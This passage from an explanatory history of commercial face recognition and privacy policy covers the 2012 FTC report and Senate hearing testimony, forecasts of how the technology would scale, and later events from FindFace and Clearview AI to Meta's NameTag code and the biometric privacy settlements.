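The commissioners voted 4–1 to release the report. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch* (Rosch, 2012) said it went "too far, too soon". Rosch argued that the FTC should act against unfair practices only where they cause tangible harm, and that its power to punish deception was enough to handle misuse. He also saw no evidence that misuse had happened or was likely soon, so companies might pay for safeguards against a problem that never came. The experiments didn't resolve that point, since they showed that identification was possible but didn't test whether anyone was abusing it.

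### The Senate hearing

Senator Franken opened his subcommittee's hearing on 18 July 2012 by citing the campus result. He said Acquisti had used a consumer-grade camera and off-the-shelf software to identify one in three "students walking across a campus". The subjects were in fact volunteers who had posed, but the experiment still supports Franken's point that private citizens could now use face recognition.

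The hearing transcript shows that the study had some influence on Franken. He told Acquisti that the work was special because it showed how a face could be "a real conduit" between a person's online and offline worlds. "Conduit" was the study's term, and Franken had used it in his opening statement to explain why face recognition worried him more than fingerprinting.

#### How soon would it work on everyone?

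Acquisti told the senators that his results did not yet scale to the whole country. He estimated that comparing one photo with pictures of 280 million US residents aged 14 or over would take more than four hours on his team's hardware. Lookalikes were another obstacle, bad lighting and turned heads reduced accuracy, and some people might have no usable photo. But he called these limits "transient, not systemic" and thought it likely that mass recognition in real time would be feasible and affordable "within a few years".

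Computing time was the weakest of these obstacles. Four hours for 280 million faces is fewer than 20,000 comparisons a second. Brian Martin, research director at MorphoTrust, which supplied face recognition to the US government, testified at the same hearing that the best systems could make tens of millions. At 10 million a second, the search would take

280 million / 10 million = 28 seconds.

Martin added that faster matching is usually less accurate, and accuracy was the harder problem. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, a search of 280 million faces would wrongly match about 280,000 people.

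Acquisti expected false matches to become rarer because error rates had been halving about every two years. Martin doubted that accuracy on good photos would keep improving at its recent pace. He expected large gains on poor photos, but over "the next couple decades". He thought a system could already pick out someone from a list of up to tens of thousands if the person walked through a controlled spot such as a metal detector. But he did not expect that within several years, even with faster computers, a system could reliably name people from a database of hundreds of millions using a camera pointed out of a window.

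Franken asked about a man who photographs a woman in a bar and wants to find out where she lives. Martin answered that the bar would be dark, she probably wouldn't be facing the camera, and the man would need some extra information, such as a mutual friend on Facebook. Franken pointed out that the man could just ask her for a picture and use a flash. Martin accepted that, but asked which database he would then search, which was a good question in 2012.

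#### Could Facebook be trusted to hold back?

Facebook's privacy manager, Rob Sherman, said its Tag Suggestions feature recognized only a user's friends and did not let people identify "random strangers". Users could switch the feature off, which also deleted their template. The templates were useless without Facebook's software.

None of this addressed the experiments, which had relied on public photos and PittPatt and would still work if Facebook kept all of Sherman's promises.

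Acquisti also doubted that such promises would last. He argued that whoever controlled a large collection of identified faces could sell recognition to everyone else, and that competition for this control would reduce privacy. He called the cautious early products "bridgeheads" that would get people used to more invasive ones. As evidence, he listed changes Facebook had made since 2006 to encourage more sharing, including new privacy settings and a feature that let friends tag a user's location.

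Sherman replied that these were ordinary product improvements, that Facebook told users about them, and that it had promised the FTC not to override existing privacy settings. But when Franken asked him to rule out ever sharing or selling faceprints along with the software to use them, Sherman said it was hard to know what Facebook would look like in five or ten years. Franken called that a fair answer and a reason for Congress to consider a law.

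Klik, a small phone app that face.com released in 2012, was meant to recognize only a user's Facebook friends, and it put their names over their faces on the screen. The security researcher Ashkan Soltani soon found a flaw that appeared to let someone use the app to identify strangers as well. Facebook then bought face.com and shut the app down. Acquisti took the episode as proof that his team's demonstration was no longer just theoretical.

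#### Is the face the problem?

Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, disagreed about the source of the harm. She said that people show their faces in public all the time, but they fear someone combining a face with everything else about them. Congress had already restricted particular uses of health and genetic information, and she suggested that it look at who may compile and sell personal data, and for what purpose.

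The third experiment partly supports her, because without birthdays and home towns the researchers could have linked a face to a name but not to Social Security digits.

Farahany's proposal would limit what a stranger can learn after identifying someone, but it wouldn't keep anyone anonymous. A protester can be in danger once the police know who she is, even if they learn nothing else about her. Acquisti's examples included a government identifying thousands of people at a peaceful protest, and Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern about free association. Protesters can leave their phones at home to avoid being tracked, but hiding their faces is harder.

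The two also disagreed about police use of face recognition. Farahany argued that because people expose their faces voluntarily, scanning them in public is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Lynch thought people still expect privacy in their images, and wanted police to get a warrant for face data.

### How the forecast turned out

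Acquisti was closer than Martin on timing. In February 2016, less than four years after the hearing, a Russian company released FindFace, an app that compared a photo of a stranger with profile pictures on VKontakte, a social network with more than 200 million accounts. In May, the Guardian reported that the app had half a million users and put its reliability at 70%. By then, some people had used it to find the profiles of women who had appeared in pornography and to harass them. Rosch had seen no evidence of this kind of misuse in 2012.

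Accuracy on good photos kept improving without the slowdown Martin had expected. The share of failed searches in NIST's tests fell 25-fold between 2010 and 2018, more than the 16-fold drop that halving every two years would have produced. The 2018 tests used galleries of up to 12 million people, far short of 280 million.

Martin was right that people would still need to check the machines' results. NIST found in 2018 that for at least 10% of images, mostly old or poor ones, the software often found the right person but scored the match no higher than it scored strangers, so a human had to decide.

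Companies also built the kind of database he had asked about. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photos from Facebook and other sites and was selling searches to police. Other companies opened face search engines to the public.

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, combined a face search engine with Meta's camera glasses and public records. Their video shows them learning strangers' names, and sometimes their home addresses, within moments of looking at them. They did not release the software. Like the 2011 phone app, this was a demonstration that did not measure how often the system works. But the students could use an existing index of photos from across the web, whereas Acquisti's team had to collect its own gallery from one community.

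Acquisti had expected social networks and other owners of the largest photo collections to control access to face recognition. That part of his forecast has been less accurate. Facebook never offered the public a way to search for strangers, and in November 2021 it announced that it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Outsiders built the search engines from photos that social networks and other sites had left publicly accessible, much as his own team had done on a small scale.

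The company, now called Meta, remained interested in facial recognition. Campbell (2026), in *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*, reported on 4 June that WIRED had found the unreleased feature's code in the app for Meta's smart glasses. The feature, known internally as NameTag, seemed designed to identify people in view of the camera. According to Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, it did not appear to be switched on, though Meta had added core parts as early as January. Meta said it was still only exploring the technology.

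Constantin (2026), in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, reported that the software had reached 50 million phones and that Meta removed it a day after WIRED's report. Meta could still launch the feature later, and code that nobody has switched on can't show how well NameTag would work. But the quick withdrawal fits Acquisti's 2012 Senate testimony that companies limited their face recognition products more because they feared customers' reactions than because of the technology. He had also predicted that "in some years your glasses" would supply the name of the person in front of you.

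### The law since 2012

Franken asked the FTC to recommend that companies get permission before creating anyone's faceprint. The FTC's October 2012 report only partly adopted his proposal, and FTC staff stated that the report was not a template for enforcement. Franken then asked the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, to examine commercial face recognition, according to EPIC's *GAO Report* (2015). The office found in *Facial Recognition Technology* that the technology fell into existing gaps in privacy law.

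The FTC has since relied on its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2023 policy statement on biometric data, it said its 2012 recommendations, including those on data security and deleting data, were still relevant. That December it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance in its stores. The agency alleged that false matches had led staff to follow and accuse innocent customers. It treated this as an unfair practice, using the power that Rosch had wanted it to use sparingly.

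Franken entered into the hearing record two state laws, from Illinois and Texas, that require consent before a company captures a person's faceprint. Facebook later agreed to pay $650 million to settle a lawsuit over Tag Suggestions under the Illinois law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the same feature. The Illinois settlement won final approval months before Facebook announced that it would delete its face templates, so that decision is poor evidence that the industry can regulate itself.

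These cases concerned a company making templates of people in photos on its own service. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned using AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet.
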